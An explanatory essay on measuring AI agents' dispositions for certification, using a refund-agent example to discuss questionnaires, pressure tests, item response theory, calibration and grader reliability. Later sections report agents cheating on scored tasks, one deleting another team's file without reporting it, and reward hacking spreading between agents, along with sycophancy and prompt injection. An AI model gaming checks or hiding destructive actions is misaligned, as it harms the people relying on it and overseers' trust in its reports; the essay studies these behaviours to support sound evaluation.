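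High reliability can result from response bias. If some models agree with everything and others disagree with everything, scores on all the forward-keyed items will rise and fall together, and alpha will be high. Across 29 tests of personality and risk-taking, Meyer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between the share of reverse-keyed items and the consistency of the models' answers, compared with −0.41 in people. Alpha reached 0.85–0.96 on tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, but consistency dropped to around zero on balanced tests. A certifier given an alpha of 0.95 should therefore ask how many items were reverse-keyed. The same problem affected tasks in which a model chooses between labelled options, for instance when the risky bet is always option B.

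Serapio-García and colleagues got high alphas from the same 300-item inventory. Agreeing with everything can't easily explain their result, because the inventory is nearly balanced. Their alphas were likely so high because they compared 1,250 characters played by one model, whereas Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models that had no character to play. A model may portray an anxious person and a calm one quite consistently and still have no consistent way of answering when nobody has told it who to be. A certificate for the refund agent would depend on the model answering consistently without an assigned character.

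Meyer and colleagues allow that models may still have dispositions. The bias could have hidden them, and statements like "I like to go to parties" may be the wrong way to look for them. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, checked whether the items suit language models. The original wording of the Big Five inventories did not pass, but items adapted for models could. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were also almost indistinguishable, with correlations of 0.92 or more, so the five scores in a profile measure only about two distinct traits.

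This 3% is the share of all the variation in scores that depends on which model is answering, while the 81–90% that Meyer and colleagues found is the share of the differences between models that comes from bias. The 3% might accurately reflect how little the models differ, because developers train their assistants toward much the same pleasant manner. Zierahn and colleagues found that this training moves scores toward socially desirable traits. Whether or not the figure is accurate, a shop choosing between two agents would learn very little from the scores.

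The same group had already argued on conceptual grounds that these tests don't measure personality in models. *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026) compares models' test responses with six defining characteristics of personality and finds that the responses fully meet none of them.

### From answers to conduct

A certifier could use a questionnaire that doesn't measure anything recognisable as personality if its scores predicted what an agent would do. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether questionnaire scores predicted behaviour in 12 instruction-trained models. The models filled in a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In one, they decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. In another, they answered a moral dilemma, then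 saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether they changed their answer. The remaining tasks measured social bias and how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

Han and colleagues used research on people to predict which traits should go with which behaviour. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the predicted direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance, at 82%, but the results for all the other models were compatible with chance.

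They also told the models to be agreeable. The models then rated themselves as far more agreeable, but how often they gave in to the user changed little, and not consistently across three wordings of the instruction. This can probably be reconciled with the finding that personality prompts shape social media posts. Writing a post in character is similar to filling in a questionnaire in character, since both are ways of presenting oneself, whereas switching an answer under pressure is a decision. The shop could probably instruct its agent to sound firm, but the agent might still grant undeserved refunds in firm-sounding messages.

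Self-reports might still be useful, because these researchers may have asked about the wrong things. Psychologists designed the Big Five to describe people, and Kocielnik and colleagues point out that even in people, correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about 0.20. A questionnaire about things that language models do might work better.

### A questionnaire written for language models

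Contreras (2026) wrote a questionnaire for language models in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. It began with 12 tendencies that AI researchers had already seen vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily and adding advice that nobody asked for. For each tendency, Contreras wrote 20 statements to rate, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five short scenarios with four possible responses each, for a total of 300 items. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

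Contreras then used factor analysis to derive the scales from the answers. One hundred statements remained and formed five groups, or factors. The result is excellent by the usual internal standards. Alpha is at least 0.93 for every factor, a model's scores hardly change from run to run, and the same factors appear in separate halves of the data.

To see how the models actually behave, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that gave them a chance to show each tendency without requiring it. Each model answered each request five times, producing 2,500 responses. 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses, and three AI models rated the full set on the same statements. No AI grader rated a model from its own developer. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

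| Factor | A high score means that the model | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI graders | People and AI graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | stays in scope and withholds judgement | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | is original, confident and opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
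| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and AI graders agreed moderately well about how the models behave, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' descriptions of themselves had almost no correlation with people's ratings, averaging 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Contreras estimated that the noise in people's ratings would still have allowed a correlation as high as 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor, so unreliable ratings don't explain the low average.

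Guardedness is the most worrying case for a certifier because it is closest to the restraint the shop wants from its agent. It is also the factor on which people's ratings were most reliable, so the ratings were consistent enough for a self-description to predict. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick also described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it well above average.

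Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 70% of the maximum possible given the noise in the ratings, although with 25 models the confidence interval includes zero. Self-reports of verbosity did not predict how many words a model wrote, but they seem to relate to whether people feel a response contains too much they didn't ask for.

For responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated 0.53 with the AI graders' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings, so an evaluator who used only AI graders would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate. The agreement between self-reports and AI graders remained after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. Perhaps language models share an idea of what a good assistant is like, and use it both to describe themselves and to judge others. That is speculative, and the evidence for the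 difference between the two correlations is thin. It comes from a single test with a p-value of 0.04, uncorrected for the study's other comparisons, and 25 models are too few to rule out a simpler explanation.

Another weakness is that the study used only twenty requests, all of them ordinary chat with no tools and nothing at stake. The questionnaire format may also be part of the problem. Contreras compared how models rated statements about themselves with what they said they would do in scenarios about the same tendencies. The two methods ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Contreras released the questionnaire for research, "not as a basis for certifying model safety or selecting models".

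### Asking about one behaviour at a time

Kocielnik and colleagues offer the best defence of self-reports. Unlike in the studies above, they ask about one specific behaviour instead of a general tendency, and they put the questions and the behaviour in the same conversation.

The questions follow the theory of planned behaviour, the psychologist Icek Ajzen's account of how people's intentions lead to action. Each item specifies an action, its target, its context and its time. A Big Five item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The corresponding item here is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". For the refund agent, an item could be "When a customer threatens a bad review over a refund that the policy rules out, I intend to refuse". In people, intentions measured this way correlate about 0.47 with behaviour.

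Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models such questions and then, in the same conversation, a card game, a test of sycophancy or a test of honesty about confidence. The average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40, which is within the human range. The correlation was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. Under identical conditions, the best correlations for the Big Five were 0.06 to 0.07. Asking specific questions clearly helps, and earlier researchers had some reason to blame the Big Five for their poor results.

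On a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, and including it lowers the overall average to 0.25. The more strongly a model stated that it intended to sort people's names without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was. Kocielnik and colleagues expected a mismatch here because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show a similar reversal. The result is still a problem for a shop that wants its agent to treat customers even-handedly, because a stronger assurance from the agent that it intends to do so could indicate more bias.

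These correlations compare a model with itself under different conditions. Kocielnik and colleagues varied each model's temperature, random seed and system prompt, and used two opposite versions of the questionnaire, for example one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains. A correlation of 0.40 means that when a model's answers shifted between these conditions, its behaviour tended to shift too. It doesn't show whether the model with the best answers also behaves best, which a shop choosing between agents would want to know.

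Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The models' answers to the sycophancy questionnaire were fairly consistent between the two arrangements (correlation 0.59), but their behaviour was not consistent at all (−0.02). In one large Qwen model, the correlation for behaviour was −0.96, so the conditions in which it gave way most with the questionnaire present were almost exactly those in which it gave way least without it.

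The questionnaire seems to influence the behaviour it is supposed to predict. A language model produces each response from all the text in front of it, including the questions it has just answered. Questions about standing by one's own judgement work like a mild instruction to do so, which the model follows a few lines later. Sycophancy is especially susceptible because it is a reaction to what somebody has just said. Implicit bias was the least susceptible and hardly changed between conversations, with a correlation of 0.98, presumably because training had fixed it too firmly for a few questions to shift. Honesty about confidence was in between.

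Self-reports are therefore least trustworthy for dispositions like resistance to pressure, the quality the shop cares about most. If an evaluator gave the agent a questionnaire and then sent in the scripted customers in the same conversation, the agent could look firmer than it will be at work, where customers don't first ask whether it intends to follow the refund policy. The evaluator could then issue a false pass. Kocielnik and colleagues advise using separate conversations for any test meant to predict behaviour after deployment. The shop could also use the effect by putting a statement of intent in the agent's permanent instructions. Nobody has shown that the effect would last through a long argument with a customer, and the evaluator would have to test the agent with the statement in place.

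Kocielnik and colleagues assigned the models 30 detailed characters, which made the self-reports more consistent from one conversation to the next. But this did not restore the link between answers and behaviour in any model that had lost it, and for honesty the link became weaker.

Two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clear overall link across separate conversations, with correlations of about 0.65. For models like these, a short set of specific questions might be enough to detect a change after an update. But the evaluator could not know in advance which models these are. The large Qwen model's correlation was 0.72 within a single conversation, almost as high as Claude 4.5 Haiku's, but fell to −0.14 across two. To find out whether the refund agent's answers can be trusted, the evaluator would have to compare them with what the agent does when customers press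 it for money, which is the test the questionnaire was supposed to replace.

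## Tests that score what the agent does

A behavioural test puts the agent in a situation and scores what it does. To test resistance to pressure, the evaluator starts with a case that the agent handles correctly when it isn't under pressure. Suppose a customer wants to return a jacket on 11 April. The shop allows refunds for 30 days after delivery, and the tracking record shows that the jacket arrived on 1 March, 41 days earlier, so the agent should refuse. Once the agent has refused a calm customer, the evaluator makes the customer harder to refuse without changing the facts.

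### Building the test

| What varies | Mild version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "I think I may still be in time" | "I am definitely still in time" |
| Status | Mentions no occupation | Claims to be a consumer lawyer |
| Emotion | Calm | Furious |
| Insistence | Asks once | Repeats the demand up to five times |

Confidence, status and emotion each have two versions, which makes eight combinations. With five wordings of each combination and five runs of each wording, the test takes 200 conversations. Every customer can repeat the demand up to five times while the evaluator notes when the agent gives in, so testing insistence doesn't require separate conversations. The evaluator can estimate the effect of status from all 200 by comparing the half that involve a supposed lawyer with the half that don't, and can do the same for confidence and emotion.

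In the earlier example, the agent paid in three of 200 conversations, or 1.5%. Suppose all three customers were certain, furious and claimed to be lawyers. Only 25 conversations had that combination, so the rate is 12% there and zero in the other 175. If the combinations made no difference, all three payments would fall in the same combination only about 1.4% of the time. The 12% is a rough estimate, because with 25 conversations the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. If all three payments came from the same one of the five wordings, the cause might be a single phrase.

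The timing of a failure also matters. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin point out that a model may resist a user's mistaken belief in one exchange but gradually adopt it over several. If the refund agent paid at the fourth demand in one conversation and at the fifth in the other two, a test with a single demand would have missed all three failures.

The evaluator also records how the decision changed. The agent may pay in full, offer a voucher that the policy doesn't provide for, or keep refusing but make up a reason. The evaluator should check payments in the log of a mock payment system rather than in the agent's messages, since an agent can write that it has refused a refund and send the money anyway.

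The calm version is the baseline. The evaluator should run it many times, because an agent that refuses this claim in only 80% of calm conversations could easily get it right the first time, and then report the difference between the calm and pressured rates. The test also needs controls in which the customer is right, because otherwise an agent that refuses everybody would get a perfect score. For example, if the furious customer attaches a carrier's record showing that the jacket arrived on 20 March, the agent should change its answer.

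None of this shows that the scenarios measure the intended construct. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested its tasks on people to check this. In each task, participants enter a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to give away, and explain their choice in about 50 words. A language model converts the number and explanation into a trait score from 1 to 5. The researchers kept a task only if people's scores on it correlated with their scores on a Big Five questionnaire, and redesigned the tasks that failed. After three rounds they had 11 tasks, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.54 in samples of 47 or 94 people. Some tasks may have passed by chance, because those that failed were redesigned and tested again. The trust task, for example, had a correlation of 0.21 and a p-value of 0.043.

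They then gave the tasks to 14 models and calculated the average squared difference between each model's questionnaire scores and its task scores. For people, the difference was 0.45. Among the larger Qwen3 models, it grew with size from 0.23 to 1.54, though these models may also differ in their training. The smallest Qwen3 model had a difference of only 0.19 because both sets of scores stayed near the midpoint of the scale, so a small difference can mean that a model has no clear tendency in either test.

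Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a task will reveal the same trait in a model as in a person. Their tasks also end once the model states a decision, and no money moves. A better check for the refund agent would be whether agents that give in during the test also pay more wrongful refunds in the shop.

### Comparing agents on a common scale

A simple count of failures gives a mildly disappointed customer the same weight as a furious lawyer. Item response theory, which psychometricians use for many large exams, takes the difference into account. In its two-parameter form, the probability that an agent passes an item is

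*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the agent's level on the construct and *b* is the item's difficulty. For the shop, *θ* is resistance and *b* is how hard the customer pushes. The discrimination *a* is how sharply the item separates agents just below its difficulty from agents just above it.

On an item with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, an agent with *θ* = 1 refuses with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82. With a tougher customer, the same agent's chance of refusing falls to 0.50 at *b* = 1 and 0.18 at *b* = 2. A less resistant agent, with *θ* = −1, has a 0.18 chance of refusing on the original item. If that item's *a* were 0.5, the two agents' chances would be 0.62 and 0.38, and the evaluator would need many more conversations to tell them apart.

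Two agents can take different items and still get comparable scores, as long as the evaluator knows each item's *a* and *b*. An evaluator could then replace items that have leaked into training data without starting again. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin want to build item banks of this kind to test dispositions, such as whether an agent abstains when it should or sticks to its sources.

In human testing, statisticians estimate *a* and *b* together with everyone's *θ* from a large table of people's answers. The estimates are good because thousands of people take the test and one person's answers reveal little about another's. An evaluator of AI agents may have 20 models, and so only 20 results from which to estimate each item's difficulty. The models are also related, because those from one developer share training data and methods, and some developers train their models on the output of other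 developers' models.

If 20 models come from four developers, five from each, and results from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 contain about as much information as seven independent models. This estimate comes from a standard formula in survey statistics, which here gives 20/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 6.7. Running each model a thousand times doesn't help, because it only makes the results for the same 20 more precise.

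The numbers also go out of date. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) object in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that such parameters depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks were analysed. Suppose one developer trains its next models to ignore people who claim to be lawyers. The lawyer item becomes easy for that developer's models but stays hard for everyone else's, so no single value of *b* describes it and the test is no longer measurement invariant. Until somebody solves this, the shop is probably better off with a separate failure rate for each kind of pressure than with an estimate of *θ*.

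### Separating knowledge from caution

Resistance to pressure is only part of what the shop needs to know. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the tracking record sometimes settles the question and is sometimes blank, in which case the agent should say that it can't tell. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin suggest treating invented answers as a matter of signal detection, with four possible outcomes:

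| | The agent gives a definite answer | The agent says it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The record settles the question | Hit | Miss (needless abstention) |
| The record is blank | False alarm (unsupported assertion) | Correct rejection |

An agent may make things up because it can't tell a good record from a blank one, or because it can tell but answers anyway. Signal detection theory measures these faults separately. Sensitivity is

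*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose the evaluator asks about 100 parcels with good records and 100 with blank ones, and agent A gives a definite answer for 90 of the first group and 20 of the second. Its *d′* is *z*(0.90) − *z*(0.20) = 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.12. An agent that answered equally often in both groups would have a *d′* of 0.

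The criterion, *c* = −[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]/2, measures how much evidence the agent needs before it answers. A negative value means the agent leans towards answering.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Handled correctly | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 85% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Agent B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 85% | 2.12 | +0.22 |

The two agents handle the same share of cases correctly and are equally good at recognising a blank record, but A makes up twice as many answers. Which one suits the shop depends on how often customers ask about blank records and how much damage each kind of error does. If 50 of every 1,000 questions concern blank records, A will invent ten answers and needlessly pass 95 customers to the staff, while B will invent five and pass on 190. B avoids five invented answers but makes 95 more needless handovers, so it is the better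 choice only if an invented answer does more than 19 times as much damage as a needless handover. The shop may be able to make A more cautious by adding a line to its instructions, but raising *d′* would probably require better tracking data or a better model.

The formula assumes that the evidence in both kinds of case varies in the same bell-shaped way, and one pair of rates is not enough to check that. It also gives no finite result when an agent makes no false alarms, because *z*(0) is minus infinity. Evaluators usually avoid this by adding half a case to each count and one to each total. With that adjustment, the same calculation works for the pressure test. Changing the answer when the customer brings real evidence counts as a hit, and changing it under pressure alone is a false alarm.

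### Checking stated confidence

An agent that does answer may sound more certain than it should. To measure calibration, the evaluator has it attach a percentage to each answer, groups the answers by that percentage, and works out how many in each group were right. With 200 invented answers about orders, the result might be:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
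| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers, is 10.5 points. The agent is most overconfident when it reports the highest confidence, which is also when customers or staff are least likely to check its answers.

Along with calibration error, the evaluator should report how much more confident the agent is when it is right than when it is wrong. This agent is right 73% of the time overall, so if it stated 73% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but its stated confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

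Real customers don't ask for percentages, so they hear words like "definitely" or "probably". Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that a model can use humble phrases and still be badly calibrated. Asking for a number may also change the answer, much as Kocielnik and colleagues' questionnaires changed later behaviour. A cautious evaluator would ask for percentages in some conversations and have people judge how certain the agent sounds in others.

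### Predicting results on new tasks

No test can include every message the shop will receive, so the scores have to support predictions about new cases. Zhou and colleagues have the most developed method for predicting performance on new cases from abilities. It also works despite the shortage of models, because it gets an item's difficulty from the item itself rather than from other models' results.

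Zhou and colleagues wrote rubrics for 18 demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences or understanding other minds. A language model applies each rubric and rates the question from 0 to 5 or above. In the Sally–Anne test, for example, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. They rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and gave them to 15 models.

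A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Researchers estimate it by plotting the success rate at each level, leaving out questions that are more demanding on another scale. Doing this for every scale gives a profile of 18 abilities. Suppose a model scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four of the scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, even though its other three abilities exceed what the question demands.

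To make more accurate predictions, they trained a statistical model for each AI system. It takes the 18 ratings, plus one for how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance of success. They judged the estimates by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data and 0.75 when they left out whole benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions matched the 0.84 but fell to 0.79 on new tasks.

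*Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, the study attributes researchers' contradictory claims about whether AI can reason to tests that demanded very different levels of the same abilities.

A shop could use such a profile to see which messages are likely to be too hard for its agent. However, the strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, which is old as of late 2026. Zhou and colleagues also say that few of their tasks involve interaction or adapting to events. More importantly, a profile of abilities doesn't show whether the agent will give in to the furious lawyer.

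### Adding tendencies to the profile

More ability never lowers the chance of success in these models, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payouts are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless agent goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, so only agents whose willingness to take risks falls in a range between the two choose the best option.

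Their formula multiplies two of the curves from item response theory:

*P* = *A* × *L*(*a*(*θ* − *b*₁)) × *L*(*a*(*b*₂ − *θ*)), where *L*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

The tendency, called a propensity, is *θ*. The band runs from *b*₁ to *b*₂, and *A* raises the peak to 1. Narrower bands get a larger *a*, so that the chance of success is always close to 0.5 at the edges. If *b*₂ is infinite, more of the tendency never lowers the chance of success, and the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

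A scale of firmness might run from −3, for an agent that gives in to anyone, to +3, for one that never changes its mind. Suppose a customer returns two jackets, one on time and one late, and insists on a refund for both. To succeed, the agent has to refund the first and refuse the second, and the band of firmness suited to this task might run from −1 to 2. With the standard settings, an agent at 0.5 is almost certain to succeed. An agent at −3 has about a 2% chance because it refunds both, and one at +3 has about a 14% chance because it tends to refuse both.

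Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities in 12 models: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each, easy enough that a wrong answer would reflect the propensity rather than a lack of ability. They then gave each model seven different instructions, ranging from extreme bias in one direction to extreme bias in the other. In most cases the measured propensity followed the instructions closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. But for introversion, the correlation was only 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for one small Qwen model.

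This is good evidence that the method detects changes. It also means a model has no single propensity score for the shop to look up, because the score depends on the instructions.

Adding propensity ratings to ability ratings improved predictions only slightly. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, it raised the AUROC by about 0.02. On six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exams, it made no clear difference when the predictor had been trained on questions from the same benchmark. When the benchmark was new to the predictor, the gain averaged 0.019 and appeared for 10 of the 12 models. Exams may be a poor test of propensities, since they offer few opportunities to please someone or take a risk. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, but they have not tested that.

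In October 2026, several members of the same group released a much larger set of materials. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 8,376 multiple-choice items and rubrics for 28 propensities, including the Big Five, cooperativeness, need for power and ten human values. One language model wrote the items, each aimed at a particular band, and another estimated the band without seeing the intended one. The second model's estimate matched both ends of the intended band for 30.5% of the items and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

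Romero and colleagues stress that this only checks the materials for internal consistency. They have not used the battery to measure any AI system, and they leave agents and long conversations to later research. The 28 propensities don't include resistance to pressure. The closest may be agreeableness and conformity, and conformity has only 48 items, the fewest of any propensity. The shop could borrow the method of writing items for a band, but it would have to write its own items.

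### What 25 scenarios can show about one job

The Gray Swan tracker, which opened in December 2026, is further along in one respect because it scores agents at work. Its four newest results, quoted earlier, ranged from 0.8% to 18.6%, but other models scored much higher. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

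The 25 scenarios take place in 11 software environments, and each variant of a scenario runs five times. That is enough to distinguish the highest scores from the lowest, but not scores that are close together. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A shop could safely conclude that it cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash in these scenarios, but its advantage over Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0%, is much less certain.

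As with success rates, the average can hide a serious weakness. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores only 4%, and that scenario might be the one that most resembles refunds. Faisal says Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps. But Gray Swan keeps the items private so they don't end up in training data, which means a shop can't see how closely any of them matches its own work.

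Running the same scenarios more often would make the result more precise for those scenarios but give no information about others. Even if the 25 were a random sample of the situations in the shop's work, and an agent never cheated in any of them, it might still cheat in up to about 11% of all such situations. If the share were any higher, a random sample of 25 would include at least one situation in which the agent cheats more than 95% of the time. Gray Swan chose its scenarios to cover ordinary tasks in general, so the uncertainty for refunds is greater.

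A good result on cheating does not imply a good result on other constructs either. On indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest, although several models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat less. A refund agent reads messages and attachments from strangers, so the shop might care more about prompt injection than about cheating. Gray Swan also has a separate benchmark for sycophancy, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%.

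Rates from different testers may not count the same acts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts an act as cheating if it falls outside the scope of the agent's task or the rules explicitly prohibit it. By that definition, deleting the other team's file would count only if the instructions had put it out of bounds. The institute uses a language model to read each run, and it treats its rates as minimums because the model may miss some cases. A buyer could not tell which agent cheats more by comparing a 3% rate from one tester with a 5% rate from another.

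How often an agent cheats also depends on what it sees its teammates do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate had cheated and got the work accepted. When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems, with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

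Vaid studied tasks with automated checks, and nobody knows whether refund agents would copy each other as readily. But if the shop runs several agents that read one another's case notes, testing a single agent with a clean file leaves out an ordinary part of the job. The evaluator can include it by adding a note to the file about an earlier customer who got a late refund after threatening to sue, and then sending in the furious lawyer.

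## Flawed tasks, unreliable graders and agents that recognise a test

The refund agent paid improperly in three of 200 test conversations. That result depends on the agent, but also on the people who wrote the scenarios, the language model that played the customers and the grader who decided which payments were improper. Caban treats these as three stages in producing the score and argues that the score loses some validity at each. The agent can distort the score further if it saw the test during training or can tell a test from ordinary use.

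### Tasks that an idle agent can pass

One quick check on a set of tasks is to run an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues, whose study Caban draws on, found that do-nothing agents passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the correct state. When a passenger asks for something the rules forbid, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes, even if it has crashed.

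An agent that scores 60% on such a test may be much weaker than its score suggests. If it passes the 38 tasks in every hundred that the idle agent passes, it has succeeded on only 22 of the 62 that required action, or about 35%. An idle agent would also pay none of the late claims in the shop's pressure test, so the evaluator should report results for genuine claims separately.

Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven and flawed grading in seven. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, broken checks underestimated performance on Chrome browser tasks by 28%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, adding test cases changed 41% of leaderboard entries.

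Researchers have since repaired some of these benchmarks. τ-bench has a successor with tighter grading, and another group rechecked all 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites. The 38% figure comes from the original τ-bench, so an evaluator who uses a later version should run the idle agent again.

### Customers played by a language model

Hiring people to play 200 customers is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a language model instead. Caban cites Seshadri and colleagues, who compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Switching simulators changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were also more polite than real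 people and asked more questions.

This politeness is a particular problem for a test of resistance to pressure. A language model told to play a furious customer may stay too polite, and the agent's 1.5% would then partly reflect how mild the simulated customer was. To check, the evaluator could have people play some of the same customers. Caban recommends running at least 50 tasks both ways and requiring an intraclass correlation of at least 0.70 between the results. This statistic is high only when the two sets of results match in size as well as in order. Caban admits that 0.70 is a round number with no particular support from research on simulators.

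The simulators were also less accurate for some speakers. The average gap between simulated and real outcomes was 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with a similar pattern for Indian English. Agents also succeeded less often with real AAVE speakers. An evaluator who simulates only customers with standard English could therefore certify the refund agent as even-handed without testing it with the customers it serves worst.

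### Graders who agree by chance

Some results need judgement. Suppose the agent refuses a refund but offers a voucher "as a gesture of goodwill", and two graders have to decide whether it gave in. They read 100 conversations of this kind:

| | Grader B: gave in | Grader B: held firm |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: gave in | 4 | 6 |
| Grader A: held firm | 6 | 84 |

The graders agree on 88 conversations, which looks good. But each of them says "held firm" 90% of the time, so they would often agree even if they never read a word. By chance alone, both would say "held firm" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of conversations and "gave in" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a total of 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

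κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each grader had said "gave in" half the time and they had still agreed on 88 conversations, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.76. Raw agreement is most misleading when failures are rare, as they usually are in certification tests. In the table, the graders agree on only four of the 16 conversations in which at least one of them saw a failure.

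Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle but can handle missing ratings, different rating scales and any number of graders. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.80 for scores used to decide whether an agent may go into use or complies with a rule, and 0.70 for other safety ratings.

Automated graders can fall well short of that. In a study by Gurram that Caban cites, two people who graded the same agent outputs agreed with a kappa of 0.835. An automatic check for particular words had a kappa of 0.049 with each of them, hardly better than chance. A single AI grader reached 0.567 and a panel of three only 0.432, so adding graders does not necessarily help. Caban advises using AI graders from at least two developers because models tend to favour output from their own family. Even that may not be enough if the graders all share an idea of what a good assistant is like, as Contreras's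 comparison of AI and human raters suggested.

A fixed rule avoids disagreement but can still be wrong. Caban's example is a rule that checks answers about the capital of France for the word "Paris", and so accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. In the shop, a rule that counts payments in the log would miss the vouchers.

Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluation to see how often researchers check their graders, and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Five of the 26 had no ratings to check because they were surveys, guides or theoretical papers, which leaves 21 of 50. Others, including the papers that introduced τ-bench and SWE-bench, use fixed rules for grading, and Caban says that agreement between graders has no meaning there. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so they don't show how common the omission is in the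 field.

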